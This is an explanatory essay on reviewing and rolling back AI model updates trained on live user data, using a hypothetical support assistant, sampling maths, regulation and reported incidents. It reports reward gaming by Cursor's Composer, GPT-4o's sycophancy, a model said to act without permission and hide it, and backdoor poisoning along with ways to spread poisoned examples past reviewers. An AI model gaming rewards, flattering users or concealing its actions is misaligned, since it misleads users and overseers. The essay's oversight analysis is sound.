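Cursor trains its Composer model by reinforcement learning on user interactions. The editor records how users respond to the model's work, and software turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards, which a training program uses to adjust all of the model's weights. Because the new version may be unexpectedly worse, Cursor runs it through automated tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if they show no significant loss. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether a person or a program makes that decision, and they don't mention anyone reading the training data.

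Cursor has a technical reason to hurry. Training works best when the data comes from the same model that is being trained, which researchers call on-policy training. If Cursor trained on data from an older version, learning would be harder and training would be more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on live users. The rate at which the model's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 percent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent, and response delay fell by 10.3 percent. These improvements are modest. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users took part, and they give no figures for refusals or the security of the code.

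Composer also learned to game its reward. It often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail a task, which avoided the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A reviewer who read all the training data would have missed this behavior, because the filter had already removed the examples that showed it.

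The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, and the model got no penalty for code it didn't write. Composer began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, any one of which could have been sensible. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. An agent that avoids risky edits might also score better on the share of edits that users keep, so that measure alone could have made the problem look like an improvement.

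Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use than in simulated training, because real users complain. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model "by definition". But in both of their cases it did not. Users also can't complain about something they don't notice, such as a model that has become more willing to help someone else write malicious code.

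### Reading time

The support company's reviewer faces the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose an update has $N$ examples of $w$ words each, the reviewer reads $r$ words a minute, and every update also takes $s$ hours of work that doesn't depend on its size, such as checking the settings and test results. With $f$ updates a day, the daily hours of review are

$$H = f\left(s + \frac{N w}{60\,r}\right).$$

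Reading the assistant's 2,000 examples of 150 words each takes 20.8 hours at 240 words a minute, an assumed speed for ordinary prose. This does not include time to check answers against the returns policy. The table gives the total hours of review per day, including half an hour of fixed work per update.

| Schedule | 2,000 examples in every update | 2,000 examples a day, however divided | Only 100 examples read per update |
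|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 3.0 | 20.9 | 0.2 |
| Daily | 21.3 | 21.3 | 1.5 |
| Every five hours | 102 | 23.2 | 7.4 |
| Hourly | 512 | 32.8 | 37 |

If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the daily schedule needs four people. A five-hour cycle with full-sized batches needs 18, and some of them would have to work at night.

The middle column shows that frequency alone adds fairly little work. If the company divides the same 2,000 examples among more updates, only the fixed work grows. Most of the work comes from the amount of data, so a company that could already read everything could still do so if it updated more often with smaller batches. Smaller batches may not work for training like Cursor's, however. Jackson and colleagues say that their reward signal is noisy and that they need large batches to make progress.

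Cursor collects billions of tokens per cycle, far more than people could read. One billion tokens is roughly 750 million words, which would take one person about 52,000 hours to read. Finishing within a five-hour cycle would take more than 10,000 people reading at once.

Delay is a problem even for a company willing to wait. One person reading six hours a day would need three and a half days to review the assistant's 2,000 examples. If the company updated the model every five hours, it would have released about 17 more versions by then, and the approved examples would come from a model it no longer used. Otherwise, it would have to hold back every later update until the reviewer finished.

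### Reading a sample

Most companies would read a sample. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 examples are bad and the reviewer reads 100 chosen at random, which takes about an hour. Each bad example has a 5 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40 percent. To raise it to 95 percent, the reviewer would have to read about 520 examples, which takes more than five hours.

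Those figures assume that the reviewer recognizes a bad example on sight. If the chance of recognizing one is $c$, the chance of finding at least one of $B$ bad examples in a sample of $n$ is approximately

$$P = 1 - \left(1 - c\,\frac{n}{N}\right)^{B}.$$

If the reviewer recognizes 70 percent of the faulty examples they read ($c$ = 0.7), the chance of finding a fault in the sample falls from 40 to 30 percent. If they recognize only 13.6 percent, the share of dangerous commands that testers stopped, it falls to under 7 percent. When the fault is invisible to a reviewer, as in the math problems that undid Llama 2's refusals, $c$ is zero and a larger sample doesn't help.

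A sample of 100 also becomes less useful as the batch grows, because the same number of bad examples is harder to find among more good ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a larger batch often doesn't dilute the harm from the bad examples.

"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" tested backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger phrase appears. The study trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016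 percent of the 13-billion-weight model's training text.

Fine-tuning, which is closer to what the support company does, gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model behaved normally without the trigger, so an ordinary test of refusals would have missed the change.

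Suppose a batch contains 250 such examples and a reviewer would recognize any of them. A sample of 100 from a batch of 2,000 is almost certain to include one. The chance falls to 22 percent for a batch of 100,000 and to about 2.5 percent for a batch of a million. Reading a fixed share of the batch would keep the chance constant, but the reading time would grow with the data.

These were deliberate attacks with a narrow aim, and accidental faults may well weaken in a larger batch. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of the backdoors, and they didn't test whether backdoors survive the full training of a commercial model. But the support assistant learns from its conversations, and anyone, including an attacker, can start one.

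An attacker could also spread the examples out. If five bad examples entered the batch each day for 50 days, a reviewer who read 100 a day would come across about 12 in all, usually none on a given day and occasionally one. Each would look like an isolated mistake, so the company should keep every rejected example in a single file and look for patterns across updates. Souly and colleagues found that spacing out the planted examples within a training run made little difference, but they didn't spread them over separate updates.

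### Code review under a flood of code

Programmers' reviews of AI-written code show what happens when the material grows faster than the number of reviewers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer completed. The company met the goal ten months later, when AI tools were writing about 90 percent of pull requests.

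| Measure | Early in the study | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

By these figures, people reviewed roughly 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The amount of careful review each person did seems to have stayed about the same even as demand grew.

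The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. Perhaps the lost human review had not been catching much, or the automated reviewers made up for it. He et al. are more cautious, because their measures miss service failures, code that will be hard to maintain and defects that nobody has found yet. They rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also studied only one company, which had unlimited budgets for AI tools and a strong push to use them.

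A flat reversal rate would be less reassuring for a company that updates a model than for one that updates ordinary software. Programmers can usually trace a software fault to a line of code and reverse that change, but if a model gradually refused fewer requests, that might not lead anyone to reverse an update.

The company's target counted completed pull requests, so it measured the gain in speed but not the decline in review. He and colleagues recommend also setting targets for the coverage and depth of review, and deciding in advance which changes may go through without a person. For the support company, this would mean reporting how many examples people read alongside how many updates it released.

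### Bundling, sorting and screening

The company could combine a week of updates into one, which saves the fixed work on six of them but makes sampling less likely to catch bad examples. If the week's 14,000 examples include 10 bad ones, a random sample of 100 has about a 7 percent chance of including at least one.

Bundling also makes a failed test harder to explain. With seven days of data in one update, the company might have to train more trial copies on parts of the bundle to find which day caused the failure. Three rounds of halving the data would usually be enough to find a single bad day, but wouldn't work if the failure came from examples spread across the week.

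Sorting examples by risk lets the reviewer spend the hour where it is most useful. Suppose software picks out the 200 examples that mention refunds, personal details or refusals, and these include 8 of the 10 bad ones. If the reviewer reads 80 of these and 20 of the other 1,800, the chance of finding at least one bad example is about 98 percent, compared with 40 percent for 100 chosen at random from the full set. The reviewer reads the 20 in case the sorting is wrong. If all 10 bad examples were among the 1,800, the reviewer would still have about a 10 percent chance of finding one.

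Sorting examples by risk requires someone to know what a risky example looks like. A list of sensitive subjects would probably have missed the math problems that weakened Llama 2's refusals. Gradient scores could help sort such data, within the limits that earlier experiments found. The assistant shouldn't sort its own examples, for the same reasons it is a poor judge of them.

Machine screening can cover every example at any speed, but people still have to deal with the alarms. If a screen wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless updates, it raises about 18 false alarms a year with daily updates and about 88 with updates every five hours, which one person can still manage. Hourly updates would bring more than 400, and staff would soon be tempted to raise the threshold for flagging.

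The code-review study also suggests that screening tends to replace human review. If the company wants both, it has to reserve hours for the reviewer, for example by requiring a person to read some of the examples that pass the screen.

### Letting the reviewers set the pace

The company could instead release updates only as fast as people can review them. One reviewer working six hours a day could review a full batch every three and a half days. If the company wants a daily update but can spare only two hours of reading a day, each update is limited to about 190 examples.

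A smaller batch may lose less than expected. Atreja's system began with only 100 question-and-answer pairs. The support assistant proposes 2,000 examples because its conversations yield that many, and many of them probably repeat what it has already learned. Limiting it to the 190 most useful examples would suit the reviewer, though each example could then have a stronger effect.

If the company slows down and applies no other update while the reviewer reads, the data still matches the model, because the live assistant is the version that produced the examples. The model goes through fewer rounds of learning, but the company can supply urgent new facts through a database in the meantime.

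The greater difficulty is commercial. Trajectory is working toward hourly updates, and Cursor presents its five-hour cycle as an advantage. A support company whose competitors update daily would be under pressure to stop waiting for its reviewer, and it might do so without anyone deciding to, as happened at the company in the code-review study.

### Approving a procedure in advance

A company that can't review every update could have a person approve the process that produces them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already does this for medical devices that contain AI, by allowing the maker to submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the plan's three parts: a description of the planned changes; the method for developing, testing and releasing them; and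 an assessment of their impact. Once the agency has authorized the plan, the maker doesn't have to file a new marketing submission for each change it covers.

The method section has the most to do with self-updates. FDA's guidance divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. According to National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance*, a plan can cover both automatic software changes and changes that involve human review. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorized plans through all three of its main routes for approving devices.

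Changes must stay within the authorized plan and the device's intended use. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) notes that the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of specifically described modifications in a plan. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* adds that the guidance covers which modifications still need a new submission.

The FDA doesn't regulate customer-support assistants, but the company could write a plan of the same shape.

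| Part of the plan | What the support company might write |
|---|---|
| Description of changes | Updates may teach new products, delivery times and the published returns policy. They may not change who can get a refund without proof of purchase. |
| Method | At most 2,000 examples a day, with a fixed learning rate and adapter rank. Software releases an update only if refusals stay within one point of a fixed reference version and no refund test gets worse. Otherwise it stops and calls the reviewer. |
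| Impact assessment | What could go wrong for customers, how likely it is, and which test or limit should catch it |

The reviewer would read this document carefully, perhaps once every three months, and people seem to judge plans more critically than single requests. Limits on measured results matter more here than limits on the text of the examples.

Like any set of tests, the plan misses changes that nobody thought to look for. This gap is more serious for a language model than for most medical devices, because a program that looks for one disease in one kind of scan can be wrong in only a few ways, whereas a support assistant can pick up a new opinion on any subject. The company could partly make up for this by having a person or an auditing agent probe a released version freely every week or so.

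The European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The provider must show in a conformity assessment that the system meets the law's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to Recital 128, the provider must also have assessed those changes at that time.

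This rule therefore doesn't require a new assessment or human approval each time the weights change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a research center on European regulation, stresses that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that assessment. A provider that expects frequent updates has a reason to define it as broadly as possible.

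Who checks the plan therefore matters. In the United States, the FDA reviews it. For most high-risk uses listed in the European law, including hiring and education, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself.

CERRE also describes how a permitted update to one system can cause problems in others. In its example, a hospital uses AI systems from several companies. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and others use that estimate to suggest anesthetic doses and set alarm thresholds on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it on data from newer patients, within its declared plan, and its estimates become more accurate. But the other systems were validated on the old estimates, so they may perform worse even though nobody has changed them. The support company could have the same problem if a fraud-detection program relied on how the assistant labels refund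 requests.

European companies have some time before these duties apply. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the law that amended the AI Act, the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high-risk AI finally published* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) replaces only the third paragraph of Article 43, so the rule on continued learning in the fourth paragraph still stands. When CERRE published its analysis in June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued guidelines on what makes a modification substantial.

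### Updates on every request

Some systems may change their weights continuously. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes training software that receives data from a live service, computes rewards from user feedback and returns new weights to the service in real time. The process runs automatically once started. As a safeguard, RLinf suggests beginning with users who have volunteered to try experimental models.

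Suppose the support assistant updated itself after each of 10,000 conversations a day. A new version would appear about every nine seconds. At one minute per version, human review would take 167 hours a day. Automated testing would also be difficult at that rate. Even SEAL's 30 to 45 seconds per copy would be too slow, and a refusal test with 1,140 prompts would require 11.4 million answers a day.

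People can't approve each update when a model updates very frequently. There might also be no single model to approve. If a company's assistant adapted separately to each customer, the company would run thousands of slightly different versions, and testing one would reveal little about the others.

The company could still confine the updates to a small adapter and discard it when the conversation ends, so that every customer starts with the same tested model and a bad update affects only one person. A reviewer could then approve the updating rule after seeing it run in a few thousand simulated conversations, including some with customers who try to manipulate the assistant. However, the assistant would keep nothing it learned from its conversations, which defeats much of the purpose of updating it.

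To keep the changes, the company could save a copy of the model every night, test it against the fixed reference and have a person decide whether it becomes the next day's starting point. By then, customers would already have used up to 10,000 versions that nobody had approved.

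## Approval before release compared with rollback afterwards

A company that releases updates without approving each one relies on rollback, which replaces the released model with an earlier checkpoint. Rollback works well if someone notices the fault quickly and before it does lasting damage. It is also the remaining protection when people approve a faulty update, as happened at OpenAI in April 2025.

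### What a rollback needs

The support company would save a checkpoint of every version it releases. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes up 16 gigabytes, so a year of daily versions fits on one large hard drive. If the latest update is a LoRA adapter, the company can restore the previous weights exactly by detaching it.

The assistant's behavior also depends on its system prompt, its reasoning setting, the tools it can call and any memory it consults. The company therefore has to save these with the weights and restore the matching versions together.

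Staff also need a measurement that changes when the model goes wrong, and a rule for acting on it. The company might track the rate of refunds granted without a receipt and restore the previous version automatically if that rate doubles over 1,000 conversations. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe how, in June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. It had intended the update to improve the length of the model's answers.

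Restoring an old version can take time. OpenAI needed about 24 hours in April 2025 because it wanted to keep the service stable during the switch. It had edited the system prompt first, which reduced the problem sooner.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update to the model combined many small training adjustments that engineers had tested separately. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

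Each of these changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses "sycophancy" to mean a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval.

Some made-up numbers show how a new reward can tip the balance. Let $m$ be an answer's score on the main signal, $u$ its score from user ratings and $w$ the weight on ratings, so that the total reward is

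$$r = (1-w)\,m + w\,u.$$

An honest answer scores 0.6 on both the main signal and the user signal, while a flattering one scores 0.4 on the main signal and 0.9 on the user signal. If $w$ is the weight on the user signal, the flattering answer has the higher combined score once $w$ exceeds 0.4. Training would therefore favor honesty at $w = 0.35$ and flattery at $w = 0.45$, though the two settings look similar.

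OpenAI reviewed the update before release. Its standard tests, including tests of the model's behavior, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares users of the new version with users of the old one, the small group that tried the update seemed to like it.

Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behavior discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it.

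The company then had to weigh good results against a few people's unease. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Staff changed the system prompt late that night and started the full rollback on Monday. OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the update validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person reported on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medication, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

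OpenAI first attributed the flattery to too much emphasis on short-term feedback (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). The later account, that several changes acted together, is more convincing because it explains why testing the parts separately found nothing. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback and found differences that could explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt that Sunday to reduce the flattery, so the two versions would have differed whatever the original cause.

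After the rollback, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat faults in personality, honesty and reliability as reasons to block one. Testers' judgments alone could block a release, even when the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

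OpenAI's own account omits the test scores, the number of testers and the size of the A/B group. Still, the company had little reason to invent testers whose doubts it had overruled. In this case the approval step produced the right warning, but the people deciding gave it too little weight. Letting testers block a launch might have stopped this update, though it would also stop some good ones.

A reviewer can't demand that nothing get worse. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, OpenAI's safety document shows that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six measures, though fewer than the August model. Its score on a mental health test fell from 51.73 to 48.68. The standard error for the new version was about 0.97, so if the old score was equally uncertain,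 the fall is a little over twice the standard error of the difference and is probably real. OpenAI disclosed the losses but released the update anyway, whereas a rule against any loss would have kept the more flattering version in use.

### Reversals in 2026

Two well-documented reversals in 2026 involved settings and prompts. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its coding agent to three changes, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the model weights were unaffected.

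| Change to Claude Code | Released | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Cleared old reasoning from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Added a system prompt line that limited the length of answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The prompt line had gone through weeks of internal testing with no measured loss, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop. The three changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like ordinary variation. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to reproduce. A support company that released several updates a week would have the same trouble working out which one to withdraw.

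OpenAI also took weeks to undo a mistake. According to its release notes, a change on 10 January accidentally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of GPT-5.2, and the company restored it on 4 February. The notes run to August 2026 and list no withdrawal of a model's weights that year. Releases may have improved, or companies may now prefer to change a prompt or release a replacement.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from release in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* reports that, in internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what the user had asked and acted without permission, and that it obscured what it had done. Rollback handles both problems badly, because a company can't always reverse an unauthorized action and takes longer to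 discover one that the model conceals.

### What an earlier checkpoint can't take back

Restoring the weights from before an update changes only what the assistant does from then on. If the updated version granted 300 refunds by mistake, the company can ask for the money back and will recover some of it. If it gave a customer's address to a stranger, the company can apologize but can't undo the disclosure. Recording which version wrote each answer would at least let staff identify which customers to contact.

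Notes are easier to overlook. An assistant with memory between conversations might have written that customers are happier when it doesn't ask for a receipt. The restored model would read that note and act on it, much as Shao and colleagues' simulated agent granted refunds because of its memory. The company can also restore Monday's memory, but would then lose accurate notes, such as a customer's new delivery address. OpenAI saw signs that users' saved memories sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

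A fault can also outlive a rollback by entering another model's training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often. Four months later, GPT-5.4 used it even more, and staff found that many of the mentions were in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of goblin mentions.

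A reward meant to encourage the nerdy style caused the rise in mentions of goblins and gremlins. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned either creature. It applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI also reuses some model-written answers to fine-tune later models, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

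OpenAI dropped the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data for creature words. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and employees testing it in OpenAI's coding tool found the same habit of using these words. The company added an instruction to suppress it. Restoring GPT-5.1's predecessor wouldn't have helped, because the habit was already in the newer model's training data.

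A reviewer who read one answer containing "little goblin" would have had no reason to object. A more harmful habit, such as waiving the receipt requirement, could spread the same way in a support assistant that trains on its own replies.

### Chains of updates

If a fault takes three days to notice and updates are daily, three later updates will have been built on the faulty one. If updates come every five hours, as they can at Cursor, the number is about 14.

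Those later updates depend on the bad one in two ways. If $D_i$ is the batch of examples for update $i$, the weights change by

$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} + \Delta(\theta_{i-1}, D_i),$$

and the model with weights $\theta_{i-1}$ wrote $D_i$. Once a bad update is in $\theta_{i-1}$, it affects both the examples and what training does with them. Subtracting the bad change from today's weights would leave 14 other changes that the company calculated for a faulty model, from text that the faulty model wrote. Separate adapters have the same problem, because each one trained with the earlier ones attached.

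The simplest repair is to return to the last good checkpoint and discard all 15 updates, which loses three days of learning. The alternative is to return to that checkpoint and redo the 14 updates that came after the first. To avoid relearning the fault, the restored model would have to write new examples using only the customers' questions. The updates would also have to run in order, because each starts from the weights the previous one produced. If each takes two hours, the 14 take 28 hours, but new updates keep falling due in the meantime, so catching up takes about $28/(1 - 2/5) \approx 47$ hours. Anyone who had to approve the original batches would have to review the new ones too.

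Slow detection also makes it harder to choose a checkpoint to roll back to. If faults take three days to surface, the company can't yet trust any version released in the last three days. With an update every five hours, that covers 15 versions, including the current one. If one update in 200 is harmful, the chance that at least one of the 15 is bad is about 7 percent. With daily updates, only four versions are in doubt, and the chance is about 2 percent.

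### When approval pays for itself

Let $q$ be the chance that an update is bad, $h$ the harm it does per hour, $T$ the hours until someone detects it and $R$ the harm that remains after a rollback, including the cost of redoing later updates. Without approval, the expected loss per update is $q(hT+R)$. An approval step that catches a share $c$ of bad updates lowers this to $(1-c)\,q(hT+R)$ but costs $D$, which covers delay, review and good updates that the reviewer wrongly rejects. Approval is therefore worth having when

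$$c\,q\,(hT + R) > D.$$

The table covers two invented updates to the support assistant. One teaches it new delivery times, and the other changes how it handles refunds, which it can pay without asking anyone. The assistant has 10,000 conversations a day, and a bad refund update makes it wrongly pay an average of \$60 in an extra 2 percent of them, or about \$500 an hour.

| Quantity | Delivery times | Refunds |
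|---|---|---|
| Share of bad updates caught, $c$ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance that the update is bad, $q$ | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Harm per hour, $h$ | \$10 | \$500 |
| Hours to detection, $T$ | 72 | 72 |
| Harm that remains, $R$ | \$280 | \$24,000 |
| Expected harm avoided by approval | \$3 | \$180 |
| Cost of approval, $D$ | \$60 | \$140 |

For the delivery update, approval costs twenty times what it saves, and even a perfect reviewer would avoid only \$5 of expected harm. For the refund update, approval is worth its cost only if the reviewer catches at least 47 percent of bad updates. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught bad updates at that rate would avoid \$41 of harm, while approval would cost \$140.

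Faster detection can replace approval. If an alarm on refunds cut the time to detection from three days to six hours, approval would avoid only \$81 of harm and would no longer be worth its cost. But no alarm reduces the remaining harm, $R$. If $R$ were above about \$47,000, approval would be worth its cost even if the company detected the fault at once.

The value of $c$ should include only the faults a reviewer catches that the automatic tests miss, since the company would run those tests anyway. It should also vary with the kind of fault, because it may be close to zero for hidden changes in what the model refuses.

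The inequality is hardest to use for rare disasters. If one update in 10,000 led to a leak that cost \$10 million, approval with $c = 0.6$ would be worth \$600 per update on that risk alone, far more than either amount in the table. A company that makes 365 updates a year cannot measure a probability that small. The company pays all of $D$, while customers bear part of $h$ and $R$, so a company that counts only its own costs will require human approval for too few updates.

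### Release to a small share first

A company can take a middle course between approving an update and simply releasing it by giving the new version to, say, 5 percent of customers and leaving the rest on the old one. After its trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change runs for a while before wider release. OpenAI has also limited an update by product. In August 2026 it put new versions of its GPT-5.6 models into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in its coding tool and ChatGPT Work, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

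How much a small release helps depends on how the company finds faults. Let $s$ be the share of customers on the new version, $V$ the number of conversations per hour, $n$ the number of conversations needed to detect a fault by counting, and $T_0$ any further delay before the harm becomes visible. The harm before detection is

$$s\,h\left(T_0 + \frac{n}{sV}\right) = s\,h\,T_0 + \frac{h\,n}{V}.$$

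Only the first part shrinks with $s$. If the harm takes three days to discover, the bad refund update costs about \$1,800 when released to 5 percent of customers and \$36,000 when released to all of them. A small release saves much less if software can recognize a wrong refund immediately. The company needs about 580 conversations on each version to detect a rise in wrong refunds from 0.5 to 2.5 percent of conversations. That takes a little over a day at 5 percent and less than an hour and a half at full release, with about a dozen extra wrong refunds either way.

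A small release is also poor at finding small faults. Detecting a rise in the fault rate from 0.5 to 0.7 percent takes about 23,400 conversations, or 47 days if the release receives 5 percent of traffic. On a five-hour cycle, even a one-day trial lasts long enough for four more updates to fall due. The company must either wait, which turns the cycle into a daily one, or build on a version that hasn't passed its trial.

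The trial has to measure whether the model behaves as intended, as well as whether users like it. OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small group first and released it because the group approved. A support assistant that gives refunds too freely would probably get better customer ratings too, so the company should have staff check a sample of refunds against the policy.

### Matching the method to the update

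Rollback is suited to harm that shows up quickly and can be reversed. Approval before release makes more sense when an update gives the assistant new powers or affects how it writes later updates.

| Update to the support assistant | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery times and product names | Automatic tests, full release, rollback | Mistakes are cheap and customers soon report them |
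| Tone and style | Conversations with human testers, then a small release | Ratings can reward the fault, as with GPT-4o |
| Refunds, or access to customers' records | Approval, then a small release | The company can't fully reverse payments or leaks |
| The reward, or the instructions for writing examples | Approval | Every later update inherits the change |

A daily batch usually mixes these kinds of examples. The company could hold back the 300 examples about refunds for human review and train on the other 1,700 without waiting. It should still test how the model handles both refunds and refusals after training on each part, since training on one subject can change behavior on another.

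Old versions also become harder to restore as people get used to the new one. OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o in August 2025 and brought it back for paying users after protests, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite a petition with more than 20,000 signatures. Customers are less likely to grow attached to a support assistant, but they may resent losing a generous refund policy they have had for a month.

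The company can also make more updates safe to roll back by limiting what the assistant can do. If the payment system holds every refund above \$50 for three days, the company can still cancel most of a bad update's costly mistakes when it discovers the fault, but honest customers also have to wait three days for their money.
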